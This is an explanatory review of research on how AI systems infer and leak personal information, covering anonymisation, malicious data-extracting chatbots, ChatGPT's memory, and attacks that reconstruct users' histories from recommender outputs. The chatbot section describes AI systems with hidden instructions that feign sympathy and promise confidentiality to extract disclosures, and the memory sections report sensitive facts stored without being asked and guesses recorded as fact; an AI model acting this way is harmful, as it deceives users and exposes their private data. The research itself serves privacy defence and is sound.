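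### Why deleting names fails, and what rewriting costs

An obvious defence is to remove identifying details before posting. Staab and colleagues ran PersonalReddit through a commercial Microsoft tool that masks names, places, organisations, dates, ages and amounts of money. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Accuracy across the attributes tested fell from 85% to 44% for facts that writers had stated outright, but only from 69% to 62% for the hardest inferences.

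The tool looks for particular kinds of words, but much of the evidence is in ordinary ones. For example, it would mask "Melbourne" but leave "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre associated with the city. It would also leave slang and references to school systems and local habits.

People are not good at spotting these clues either. In *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), 240 Americans judged what a model could infer from short texts and did only a little better than chance. When they rewrote the texts to prevent an inference, they succeeded 28% of the time, more often than Rescriber, a tool designed for the job, but less often than ChatGPT. Most people paraphrased, which worked least well because new wording can carry the same clue. Making the text vaguer or more ambiguous worked better.

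In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) use a language model's ability to infer personal attributes to protect privacy. The model first guesses the writer's attributes, as an attacker would. It then rewrites the text to remove the clues behind its guesses, and can repeat the process on the new version. Across 13 models, this protected privacy better than commercial tools, which mask words with asterisks, and left the text more useful. Fifty people who compared the results consistently preferred the models' versions.

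Rewriting still loses some meaning. "I always get stuck waiting for a hook turn" might become "I always get stuck waiting to turn", which hides the city but is useless to someone asking how to handle hook turns. If the place, illness or job is the subject of the post, no rewrite can hide it without losing the point. In *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025), the privacy gains from repeating the process with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, levelled off after four rounds.

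This defence usually requires sending the original text to a powerful model on a company's servers, so the user reveals private information to that company to hide it from others. *GRASP* (2026) avoids this with a small model that runs on the user's own device. It removed substantially more private information than methods that use leading commercial models, and its overall balance between privacy and meaning was comparable or better. Where the balance was only comparable, removing more private information must also have removed some meaning.

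Desai and colleagues found that having AI rewrite a text only partly prevents a model from recognising its author. Model refusals also offer little protection. In 2023, models from OpenAI and Meta refused none of the PersonalReddit requests, while Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block such work, because each step looks like harmless searching or summarising.

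### Chatbots that steer the conversation

A chatbot can ask questions to draw out clues that a user's Reddit posts lack. Staab and colleagues tested this in simulation because they thought testing it on real people would be unethical. One copy of GPT-4 played a friendly companion with secret instructions to find out the user's age, sex and home location. Another copy played the user, with an invented identity and instructions not to reveal those facts.

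In one conversation, the chatbot pretended to live in Toronto, described the winter festivities there and asked about local traditions. The simulated user, a software engineer in Zurich, replied with Christmas markets, fondue and mulled wine. Across 224 conversations with 20 simulated users, the chatbot's first guess was right 59% of the time. Its accuracy was 60% for location, 50% for age and 68% for sex. Guessing sex at random would be right about 50% of the time.

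The simulation may have made the task too easy. The simulated users were instructed to be specific and to let their answers strongly reflect their identities, so they were bound to give clues. A real person might give shorter answers, change the subject or lie.

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, ran the experiment with people. They randomly assigned 502 participants to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three openly available models with four sets of hidden instructions:

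- The benign chatbot simply held a conversation.
- The direct chatbot asked for personal information at every turn.
- The user-benefit chatbot answered the user's request first, and then asked.
- The reciprocal chatbot also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

Participants could talk about anything. They knew only that the study concerned their experience of the chatbot. Afterwards, the researchers explained the study's real purpose and let participants withdraw their data. An extraction program counted the personal details in each conversation across 103 categories. Its counts agreed well with a researcher's coding of 60 conversations (kappa = 0.82).

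All three malicious chatbot designs collected significantly more personal information than the benign one. More than 90% of the people who talked to them disclosed something, and over 80% answered every personal question. When the researchers separately offered people a form to fill in for a more personalised chat, only 24% disclosed anything and 6% answered everything. People mostly gave the chatbots basic details, most often their age, hobbies and country, but some also revealed health conditions and income.

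Zhan and colleagues call the social strategies the most effective, but this depends on what counts as success. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most data, in similar amounts, while the reciprocal one collected significantly less. However, people saw the first two as riskier and gave them more false answers. Of the 40 cases of false information the researchers confirmed in a sample of participants, 33 came from users of those two chatbots and four from users of the reciprocal one. People trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the benign one.

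The study measured only what participants disclosed directly, not what a model could infer from the rest of the conversation. The participants were paid volunteers on a research platform, who may have been more willing than ordinary users to answer questions, or less willing to discuss real troubles. But because the team assigned the chatbots at random, the differences between the designs are good evidence that the hidden instructions changed how much people disclosed. Writing such instructions takes little technical skill, and several public platforms let anyone publish a chatbot that uses them.

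## ChatGPT histories: what is inferred, what is stored and how users react

A ChatGPT history can be far more personal than Reddit comments, which people write for strangers, because one account may hold years of private questions about work, illness and family. The provider has the whole history, and ChatGPT also saves some conclusions about the user in its memory.

### Personality from everyday chats

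For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and the United Kingdom. The participants also took a standard test of the Big Five personality traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion and openness. The researchers sorted the chats by topic and trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that classifies text, to place each person in one of three groups for each trait.

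Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that models predicted personality traits with 61% accuracy at best. They did particularly well on agreeableness and emotional stability but poorly on conscientiousness, and they improved with longer histories. For extraversion, chats about relationships and personal reflection raised accuracy 44% above the baseline.

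Even with that gain, the model would put more than half of the people in the wrong group if the three groups were equally large. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and 44% more than a third is 48%. Likewise, 61% is well above chance for three equal groups, but much less impressive if half the participants belong to one of them. Cögendez and colleagues report that the models beat chance "in multiple cases", so presumably not in all. They consider the risk to any one person small and worry more about large manipulation campaigns. Guesses that are only somewhat better than chance can still help a propagandist who writes to a million people.

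Researchers were predicting personality from online behaviour long before chatbots became popular. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) explains that a program can learn to do this from a large set of people whose personality scores and digital traces, such as playlists, browsing histories or Facebook Likes, are both known. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell found that a program using Likes judged personality more accurately than people who knew the user. Cögendez and colleagues compared their models with chance, not with human judges, so their study can't show whether the same is true of chats.

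A chatbot infers a user's personality more accurately when it is instructed to assess it. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), 566 Americans each exchanged 15 messages with a version of ChatGPT and then filled in a personality questionnaire. When ChatGPT had instructions to assess personality, its guesses had an average correlation of 0.44 with the questionnaire results, which means they accounted for about 20% of the differences between people. When it simply acted as a helpful assistant, the correlation was 0.12 and the guesses accounted for about 1% of the differences, so a few ordinary requests for help revealed very little about personality.

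Models can guess poorly even from richer material. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences, and concluded that the models' ability to infer personality was still limited. The models in all these studies are well behind the best of late 2026, though, so the results may understate what a provider could now infer from a long chat history.

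### Country, sex and age without the self-descriptions

Simpler facts are easier to infer. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, sex and country. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. The median user had disclosed some personal information within the first 14% of their history.

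The researchers then used Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta, to remove messages in which users described themselves, such as one that begins "As a single mother". They used the same model to guess the three facts from what remained of 1,057 histories.

| Fact | Weighted F1 | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | Misplaced about a quarter of Nigerians and half of Pakistanis, often as Americans or Britons |
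| Sex | 0.76 | Took half of the women for men |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | Identified nobody aged 45 or over correctly |

Weighted F1 is like macro F1, except that larger groups count for more. Always answering "India", the most common country, would score about 0.26. Most of the evidence for country and sex appeared in the first 5% of a history, so an observer would not need the whole history.

The country score probably includes some easy cases. The filter looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, but not about place. Zaman and Garimella say in their introduction that they removed named entities, but in their methods section they describe using the program that detects place names only to count disclosures. So a question about buses in Lagos may have stayed in the data. Many Brazilians presumably also wrote in Portuguese, which would have made their country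 easy to guess.

An examination of 600 of the model's explanations found four stereotypes behind many of its guesses. The model took technical subjects as a sign that a user was male, technical skill as a sign that they were Western, fluent English as a sign that they were American and contemporary interests as a sign that they were young. Such rules can be accurate on average and still fail a whole group. A model that assumes every programmer is a man will usually be right, but it will be wrong about every woman who programs. The error incidentally gives these women some privacy, but any system that personalises based on the guess will treat them as men.

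A further comparison of 212 participants, all Indian, added Google search and YouTube histories. Searches were better evidence of religion and income, while ChatGPT histories were better evidence of age, education and voting preference. Only 38 participants were women and only 18 were aged 45 or over, so finer differences are uncertain. Still, someone who already has a person's search history would evidently learn something new from their ChatGPT history.

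### What ChatGPT stored about 65 people

Researchers chose the questions in those studies, whereas Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined which information ChatGPT had stored. They recruited 80 users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who used their right under European data protection law to obtain a copy of their ChatGPT data and donated it. Each had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days of active use.

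The donated files record every use of "bio", the internal tool ChatGPT uses to save memories. The researchers traced each use back to the message before it to see what had prompted the entry. They found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 people. In the conversations that produced memories, ChatGPT saved about one entry for every eleven messages from the user.

Users had asked for very few of these memories. The researchers searched the triggering messages for phrases such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory", and found an explicit request for 84 entries, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without one. This search would miss requests such as "from now on, call me Sam", and the phrases the researchers list are English, though 30 of the 65 people mostly used other languages. The true share of requested memories could therefore be higher than 4%, but it would have to be many times higher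 for them to be the majority. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, but most of these entries did not arise that way.

To find sensitive entries, Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, classify the memories using European law's definitions of personal data and special-category data (such as health and religion). It classified 28% of entries as personal data and 7% as special-category data. The memories of 54% of participants contained special-category data, and those of 35% contained health information.

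These percentages are rough. When two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time. If the true shares were 28% and 7%, answering "no" for every entry would be right 72% of the time on personal data and 93% on special-category data, an average of about 82%, which is better than GPT-4o's 74%. Dash and colleagues do not report whether GPT-4o labelled too many or too few entries as containing these kinds of data, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

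The finding conflicts with OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), in which the company wrote that it was steering ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. If GPT-4o's labels are about right, about 140 entries held special-category data. Even if all 84 explicit requests had concerned such data, about 60 of these entries would have been stored without an explicit request.

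GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of entries, and it agreed with the human labellers on this category 93% of the time. The category includes a lot of harmless material, such as "User describes their hair as looking like a basket of bananas." Nearly three-quarters of these entries recorded a desire, which includes any preference or goal, while only 14% recorded an emotion. Other entries are much more intimate. One records a fear of failure in career decisions, and another that marijuana helps the user slow down.

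ChatGPT mostly stored goals and intentions, which last longer than moods. Dash and colleagues think this reflects ChatGPT's purpose. An advertising platform can work with broad interest categories, but an assistant that helps with someone's plans over several months needs a record of what the person is trying to do. An outside observer would learn far more about the person from that record than from a list of interests.

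### From "bands like Nirvana" to "User likes Nirvana"

Dash and colleagues write in their summary that 84% of memories were directly grounded in what users had written. That figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history, which includes memories ChatGPT had written earlier. The overlap was 47% with only the message that triggered the memory, 63% when the rest of the user's messages in the conversation were included, and 70% when earlier memories from that conversation were added. This is weaker evidence of grounding than the summary implies, because a long history will contain most common words anyway, and a mistaken memory would count as support for the next one.

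In a second, more direct test, GPT-4o read each memory alongside the user's history and graded how well the history supported it. Two researchers checked 50 of these grades and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time.

| Support for the memory | Share of entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | A user who wants help with questions for a job interview is "preparing for a job interview" |
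| Logically inferred | 14% | A user who wants cheap meals for more energy is trying to improve energy levels through diet |
| Weakly supported | 5% | A user who wants bands like Nirvana likes Nirvana |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% | A user's name, which may have come from an uploaded file that GPT-4o could not see |

Most memories did reflect what people had written. The Nirvana example is a small error of a kind that can matter more elsewhere. The user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a sensible guess, since most people who make the request probably do like the band, but the user could also be choosing music for a brother's birthday or writing about the 1990s. ChatGPT recorded the guess as a fact about the user, with no sign that it was uncertain.

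A wrong guess about a rock band leads to a few bad recommendations. But if a user writes "Give me medicines like lithium", a drug for bipolar disorder, an assistant using the same reasoning might save "User takes lithium", when the user may be a nursing student. Anyone who later read that memory, or a reply that drew on it, could not tell that it began as a guess.

The example also makes the distinction Monteiro and colleagues draw between memory and inference less clear. The 14% of entries that were logically inferred and the 5% with weak support go beyond what users had stated, but ChatGPT stored them in the same form as facts.

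The small sample limits how far these numbers apply to other people. Nearly three-quarters of the donors were men, all were regular users, and some may have contributed many more entries than others. Even for a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 35% with stored health information would be at least ten percentage points in each direction. A larger audit, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), examined 7,051 ChatGPT memory entries for health disclosures and found 2,899. Overall, 78% of women's entries and 85% of men's received the lowest privacy score, "no risk", while 3% to 4% received one of the two highest. A user with dozens of entries may therefore have one or two that pose a higher privacy risk.

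### How ChatGPT's memory has changed

Dash and colleagues studied entries from an older kind of memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote them during a conversation, relying on strong cues such as an instruction to remember a trip, and the list tended to go out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reads past chats and works out what to carry forward.

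Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the default version could also draw on uploaded files and, if the user had connected it, Gmail. The following month, OpenAI began releasing a new version built around dreaming, starting with paying customers in the United States. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers.

OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory by how well it helps with later requests. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the company's scores for the 2025 and 2026 systems. The score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, for following the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and for staying accurate over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. None of these scores measures whether ChatGPT should have remembered the information.

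Keeping memories up to date can require ChatGPT to make inferences. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT changes a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July to one that the user went there in July 2026. If the user cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, the update could replace an accurate memory with a false one.

The summary that users see may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. A "Sources" list below a reply can show which chat, file or email contributed to it, but may not show every factor. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT mention a fact less often but doesn't delete it. To remove a fact entirely, users have to delete it from memory and from every chat, file or connected app that contains it.

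Some users miss the old list. In the OpenAI forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one says they used explicit memories as configuration instructions and that the new system disrupted this. Users can switch back where OpenAI offers the choice. The old list was also much easier for outsiders to audit, because each entry was a separate sentence with a message that had triggered it, whereas ChatGPT continually rewrites the summary from many conversations.

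OpenAI's statements about sensitive facts have also changed. In 2024 it promised to steer ChatGPT away from saving health details unprompted. On its current help page, it warns that "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT", and recommends reviewing the settings or using a temporary chat, which creates no memories. OpenAI may still train the model to avoid saving such details, but the warning leaves users with much of the responsibility for keeping them out of memory.

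### When a reply or a shared link gives facts away

Memory can also make the output reveal details about the user to other people. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, someone asks for take-out food that is still available that night. The personalised reply starts from Portola Valley and Ladera, the area in California where the user lives. In another, the reply recommends restaurants with proper tables because the user dislikes cramped solo seating. Neither request contains these details, so someone looking over the user's shoulder would learn them from the reply alone.

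ChatGPT may also use memory to write better web searches, for instance by adding a location or dietary preference to a search for restaurants. The search can then send part of the user's profile outside the conversation, even if the user's question didn't include it.

Users can share conversations through a link. OpenAI leaves out the list of memory sources, but a reply may still contain a remembered fact. A user who checks only their own messages before sharing could miss it.

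Many shared chats directly leak private information that users typed in themselves. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) analysed 100,342 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini in *Chatbot Confessions*. Using an automated system, they found private or sensitive data in 8,131 of them, or about 8%. Among the conversations with a privacy risk, 49% contained user identifiers and 40% contained locations. Health information, financial details and access credentials such as login tokens were much rarer, at 3% to 4% each, though leaking a single working token may do more immediate harm than leaking a home town.

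The 8% is much lower than Zaman and Garimella's 34.5%, but it is a percentage of conversations that people chose to share, while the 34.5% is a percentage of all messages in donated histories. The two figures also rely on different definitions of personal information, and people may avoid sharing their most private chats.

In longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter, compared with the 25% expected if they were spread evenly. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users gradually lose awareness of privacy. The order of the work could also explain the pattern. Someone drafting a complaint may discuss the argument first and supply a name, address and account number only when the letter is nearly ready. A warning just before the user creates a link would help in either case.

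### Rewriting a question before ChatGPT sees it

Dash and colleagues propose a tool, Attribution Shield, that acts before ChatGPT stores a memory. It predicts what ChatGPT might remember from a question, alerts the user if the memory would be sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it suggests replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

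To predict ChatGPT's memories, the researchers used three openly available models with between 20 and 32 billion weights. They either trained a model on about 87 examples from five users or put ten examples in its instructions. Two researchers compared one model's predictions with ChatGPT's real memories. They rated 78% of the predictions as highly similar when the model had been trained, and 84% when it had examples in its instructions. OpenAI's exact method is secret, but a small set of examples was enough to imitate it fairly well.

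The researchers also used the imitation to test what would happen if ChatGPT saved a memory from every question. The share of memories with sensitive information rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. The total amount of sensitive information would grow much more than that share, because ChatGPT had saved a memory from only about one question in eleven.

The rewriting test used about 36 questions. GPT-4o compared each original with its rewrite and chose the version that attributed less to the user personally. It chose the rewrite for 94% of questions with the trained models and 100% with the models given only examples. Two researchers, who agreed with each other 83% of the time, reached similar results. They also judged that ChatGPT's answers remained useful for 87% of the trained models' rewrites and 91% of the other models' rewrites.

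A sentence can be less personal and still reveal the same fact. A question about strategies for quitting cannabis may come from a worried parent or a doctor, but many people who ask it will want to quit. ChatGPT made a similar inference when it saved a user's musical taste from "Give me bands like Nirvana", a request that was already neutral and did not state the user's tastes. Dash and colleagues did not test the most important question, which is whether ChatGPT would have stored the sensitive fact after seeing the rewritten questions.

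Some questions also need personal details. One participant described her age, weight, symptoms and a high blood-sugar test result, and asked whether she might have diabetes. A generic question about the signs of diabetes would protect her privacy better, but the answer could not address her test result. If her main concern is ChatGPT's memory, a temporary chat would be a better choice, although OpenAI would still receive the question.

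The researchers ran the Shield on their own servers, which is a practical advantage over sending text to a commercial chatbot for anonymisation. It took less than half a second per question, but models of this size still need more computing power than many home computers have.

### Which inferences users accepted

People do not necessarily object when a system infers things about them. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users about 12 inferences each from their own histories, 215 in total, and asked how they felt about the inferences.

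They built a tool called the Reflective Layer for this purpose. It first extracts factual observations from the user's messages and links each one to its source. A language model then combines related observations into inferences about identity, personality, interests, behaviour, relationships or goals, each with a confidence score. Suppose Alice, who wanted help with an email about sick leave, has also mentioned another fever and promised to send a client some work that night. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill.

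The tool also estimates how sensitive each inference is, so that participants can look at the more sensitive ones first. It uses contextual integrity, a theory in which privacy depends on whether information is shared in a way that fits the setting it came from. For example, a patient expects a doctor to know about a diagnosis but not to tell an employer.

Participants rated the inferences for relevance, usefulness and intrusiveness, and described their emotional reactions. They also considered three uses: better conversations, advertising, and outside apps that act for them. They then outlined the limits they would place on access.

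On average, participants reacted with more curiosity and interest than distress, even though the tool prioritised sensitive inferences. But most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these inferences were wrong or gave a distorted picture of the participant. Others were correct, but the participant wanted them hidden or thought ChatGPT had no good reason to know them.

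The remedies participants preferred depended on what made them uncomfortable. Some wanted to correct or remove misleading inferences. Others accepted that an accurate inference existed but wanted to restrict who could use it. Most were comfortable with the company behind the chatbot making and using inferences, even if they were generally very concerned about privacy, but were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the same information.

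Eighteen people are too few to estimate how common these views are among ChatGPT's users. People who will upload their chat histories for a study may also be less worried about having them analysed than those who refuse. The reactions are more useful for identifying what people object to. Accuracy alone does not determine whether people object, because a true inference can be unwelcome in one context and useful in another, and a harmless one can annoy someone because it is wrong.

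Monteiro and colleagues conclude that users need control when a system makes an inference about them, while it stores that inference, and when it shares it. ChatGPT's memory settings mostly address storage, by letting users correct and delete what is kept. To prevent an inference from entering memory, users have to turn Memory off or remember to open a temporary chat before asking their question.

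## Recommender systems: recovering a user's history from the output

A recommender system usually keeps its inputs private, including the record of what each person bought, watched or clicked, but some of its output is public. Since at least 2011, researchers have been working backwards from the output to the private record.

### Purchases that show up in public lists

A shop that displays "Customers who bought this item also bought" is publishing the results of collaborative filtering, which makes recommendations from patterns in many people's behaviour. Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues showed in *You Might Also Like* (2011) that changes in these lists over time can expose one customer's purchase, even though a list names nobody and may reflect thousands of purchases.

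Suppose an observer knows from public reviews that a customer owns five unrelated things, among them a beekeeping manual and an old jazz record. The customer then buys a book about living with bipolar disorder. The shop's similarity score between the book and each of the five items rises, because one more customer now owns both. The book may then enter or climb all five items' lists of similar items at about the same time. Few other customers own the same five things, so the observer can conclude that this customer probably bought the book.

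The basic method is a count. If A is the set of items the observer knows about, then for each other item t:

score(t) = number of items in A whose lists t has just entered or climbed

When the score passes a threshold, the observer infers a purchase. A higher threshold gives fewer but more reliable inferences. The observer only has to read public pages repeatedly, without buying anything or breaking into the shop's systems.

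Recovering a user's history works best for unusual purchases by unusual customers, because one sale can reorder the recommendations under an obscure book but barely affects those under a bestseller. Predicting what someone will like, by contrast, works best for people with common tastes. Calandrino and colleagues compared the two approaches on Hunch, a site that based recommendations on users' answers to personal questions and also published statistics about those answers. For eight simulated users, their method got 74% of the secret answers right, while a predictor using the same statistics got 34%.

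They also tested the method on real users and on a simulated film recommender built from Netflix ratings:

| System | People | What the observer knew about each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunch | 5 volunteers | 15 answers | A third of the secret answers, with no errors |
| LibraryThing, a book catalogue | 3 very active users | 200 books | 6 inferences per user at 90% accuracy, or 58 at 50% |
| Last.fm, a music service | 9 users | 500 most-played tracks | For one user, 7 correct inferences at 70% accuracy, or 557 at 21% |
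| Simulated film recommender | About 1,570 active users | Half of their ratings | 4.5% of a month's ratings at 90% accuracy, or 7.5% at 80% |

The tests on real users were very small. Each Hunch volunteer had five secret answers, so a third of the total is about eight answers. The observer also had to get the volunteers to answer all the chosen questions at about the same time. On LibraryThing, many errors came from public libraries with accounts. A library with thousands of books may own everything the target owns, so its new books affect the same lists as the target's.

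The film simulation is better evidence because the researchers knew every rating. It also shows that the method recovers few ratings when its inferences have to be reliable. The active users made about 1,510 ratings that month, so 4.5% of them is about 68 correct inferences across 1,570 people. The researchers limited the simulation to 10,000 users because, with all 460,000 in the dataset, dozens of people would typically have rated the same two films on the same day. They conclude that customers of larger sites are generally safer.

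On Amazon, the researchers had no purchase records, so they could confirm an inference only if the customer later reviewed the item. One customer, whom they call Mr Smith, had reviewed many gay-themed books and films. A gay-themed film entered the related-items lists of five items he had reviewed, and its sales rank improved from just under 50,000 to under 20,000. The program inferred that he had bought the film, and he reviewed it within a month. The researchers present three such cases out of 290,182 inferences, so the error rate is unknown. Mr Smith's reviews had already made his interest public, so the method would do more harm to someone who reviews cookery books under their own name and buys the film privately.

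Calandrino and colleagues also describe a more active method, aimed at systems that recommend what a user's closest matches have chosen. The observer starts with roughly eight of the target's items, which are enough to single out an average user among hundreds of thousands, and creates several fake accounts containing only those items. Each fake account's closest matches are then the other fakes and the target, so any new item the system recommends to a fake account must come from the target's history.

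Sites can make it harder to recover a user's history by shortening the lists or by updating the lists for rare items only a few times a year. An opt-out helps only if it keeps a user's data from affecting what other people see. Amazon let customers exclude a purchase from their own recommendations, but the purchase could still affect everyone else's lists. Princeton CITP's *You Might Also Like* (2011), a blog post about the research, warns of the same risk in any feature that adapts to sensitive user actions.

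### From the items on a page to past clicks

A personal front page reflects one user's behaviour, unlike public lists, which combine many people's. In *On the User Behavior Leakage from Recommender System Exposure*, Xin, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested whether the items a system showed someone were enough to reconstruct their earlier clicks. They argue that companies guard click records closely but give more people access to logs of what the system displayed, for instance when departments share data.

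The researchers used records from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer platform, and MIND, a dataset from a news website. They trained a model to predict, from ten items the system had shown a user, the five items the user had clicked just before. The model's input did not include which of the ten items the user went on to click. The researchers trained it on 80% of the users and tested it on others. An observer would therefore need both clicks and displayed items for many people to train such a model, but only the displayed items for the target.

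| | Zhihu | MIND |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the dataset | 64,573 | 34,376 |
| Past clicks found with 5 guesses per click | 14.5% | 58.6% |
| Past clicks found with 10 guesses per click | 23.6% | 87.7% |

The 87.7% on MIND was measured with ten guesses for each of five clicks, or up to 50 guesses in total. The best model therefore found about 4.4 of the five clicks, along with as many as 45 wrong answers. On Zhihu it found about 1.2 of the five. An observer who saw an article about bankruptcy among the 50 guesses would have little reason to believe that the user had read it.

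Guessing 50 articles at random would recover only about 0.15% of a MIND user's clicks. But many news readers click on the same few stories, so a fairer baseline would guess the 50 most popular articles for every user. Xin and colleagues do not report this baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 87.7% comes from the individual's page and how much from the articles' general popularity.

One defence is to replace some of the recommended items with others. On Zhihu, replacing a random 20% of the items with random items from the catalogue cut the leakage by about 40% and kept about 80% of the recommendation accuracy. This loss of accuracy is expected, because a random item from a catalogue of 64,573 is almost never one the user wants, so replacing a fifth of the recommendations removes about a fifth of the successful ones.

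A system can keep its recommendations more accurate by replacing the items least like the user's history, but the items most like the history, which reveal the most about it, then stay on the page. The defence was also tested only against a model trained on unaltered pages. An observer who knew about the replacements could train a new model on altered pages, which might regain some of the accuracy lost to the defence.

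Recommendations can also reveal attributes of the person who received them, such as age, gender and occupation. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, trained programs to infer these attributes from recommendation lists. In the scenario with the least access, the observer is another user who has the target's lists and knows some other people's attributes. The paper's headline accuracies are 76.4% and 64.8%, but how good these are depends on how common each attribute is.

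### Recovering the prompt from the probabilities

A recommender built on a language model turns the user's record into text. The user may type only "Recommend me a movie", but the system then looks up the user's details and history and writes a much longer prompt. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems*, describe it as four parts joined together:

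P = [task instruction; context; user profile; past items]

In an invented example, the prompt might contain the user's age and gender (34, female), four films she liked, two she disliked, and a question about whether she would enjoy a seventh. The model may answer only "Yes", which reveals very little about her. But to produce that word, it calculates a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. These thousands of values depend on everything in the prompt, and Wang and colleagues used such probabilities to reconstruct prompts.

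The method, known as inversion, works as follows:

1. A small network converts the probabilities into a form that a second language model can read.
2. The second model, trained for this job, writes several guesses at the original prompt.
3. The observer submits each guess to the recommender and collects the new probabilities.
4. The observer keeps the guess whose probabilities are most like the original ones.

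To train the second model, the researchers wrote 1.5 million artificial prompts about films and 1.5 million about books, using public ratings that the recommenders had not been trained on. They then attacked two recommenders, TallRec and CoLLM.

| Recommender and subject | Past items recovered | Age and gender both exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| TallRec, films | 64.7% | 87.0% |
| TallRec, books | 34.6% | 83.4% |
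| CoLLM, films | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| CoLLM, books | 26.1% | 28.3% |

The figures in the paper's summary, nearly 65% of items and 87% for age and gender, are thus the best of four results. CoLLM also feeds the model numerical patterns from other users' behaviour, which seems to interfere with the reconstruction. Books were harder to recover than films, partly because their titles are longer and partly because 17% of the book titles in the test had never appeared in the training prompts, compared with 4% of the film titles. Scores also fell by about 20% to 24% as the number of titles in a prompt rose from three to eleven.

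The program reached 87% by recovering a short, predictable sentence in the prompt that stated the person's age and gender. It did not deduce their age from their taste in films. Where the source data had no ages or genders, the researchers had filled them in at random, and nobody could infer a random age from a list of films. If a recommender left these details out of its prompts, this method could not recover them, although an observer could still try to guess them from the titles.

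When Wang and colleagues deliberately spoiled TallRec's training, its recommendations became much less accurate, but the recovery program still recovered 62.5% of the films. The probabilities carry traces of the prompt even when the model uses it poorly.

The observer needs the target's probabilities and must also be able to send the recommender many queries of their own and see the probabilities for those. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could intercept the probabilities between the language model and the rest of the recommender, or that a malicious user might obtain them. Interception would normally require getting past encryption or breaking into a server, and users usually see titles, not probabilities. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, a survey by He, Chen and colleagues (2025), notes that outsiders in practice may see only a ranked list. Wang and colleagues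 attacked recommenders they had trained themselves and did not show that any deployed service exposes what the method needs. For now, their result is mainly a reason for companies to avoid sharing these probabilities.

### Testing whether someone's history is in the prompt

Some recommenders also teach the model the task by adding a few worked examples to the prompt, each showing what another customer had chosen and what the system recommended next. Dana's viewing record may therefore be included in the prompt for a stranger's request.

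*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an outsider can tell that a particular person is among those examples. Unlike inversion, this requires only the recommended items from the system's output, but the outsider must already know the person's history and what the system had recommended to them.

The simplest method is to ask the model whether it has seen this user. With Llama 3, a small open model, this worked perfectly on films, books and beauty products. Two other methods look more like ordinary requests:

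- The outsider submits the person's history, asks for recommendations and counts how many match the earlier ones. Many matches suggest that the model is copying from an example in the prompt.
- The outsider replaces some items in the history with very different ones. If the recommendations hardly change, an example in the prompt is probably holding them in place.

He and colleagues tested each method on equal numbers of people who were and were not in the prompt. Answering "yes" every time would give an F1 score of 0.67, so only scores well above that are meaningful. The altered-history method scored between 0.95 and 0.995 with Mistral, another small model, but between 0.57 and 0.87 with Gemma 3, so its worst result was below the score for always answering "yes". The researchers also chose the cut-off that worked best for each model and dataset, which an outsider could not do without known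 cases to practise on.

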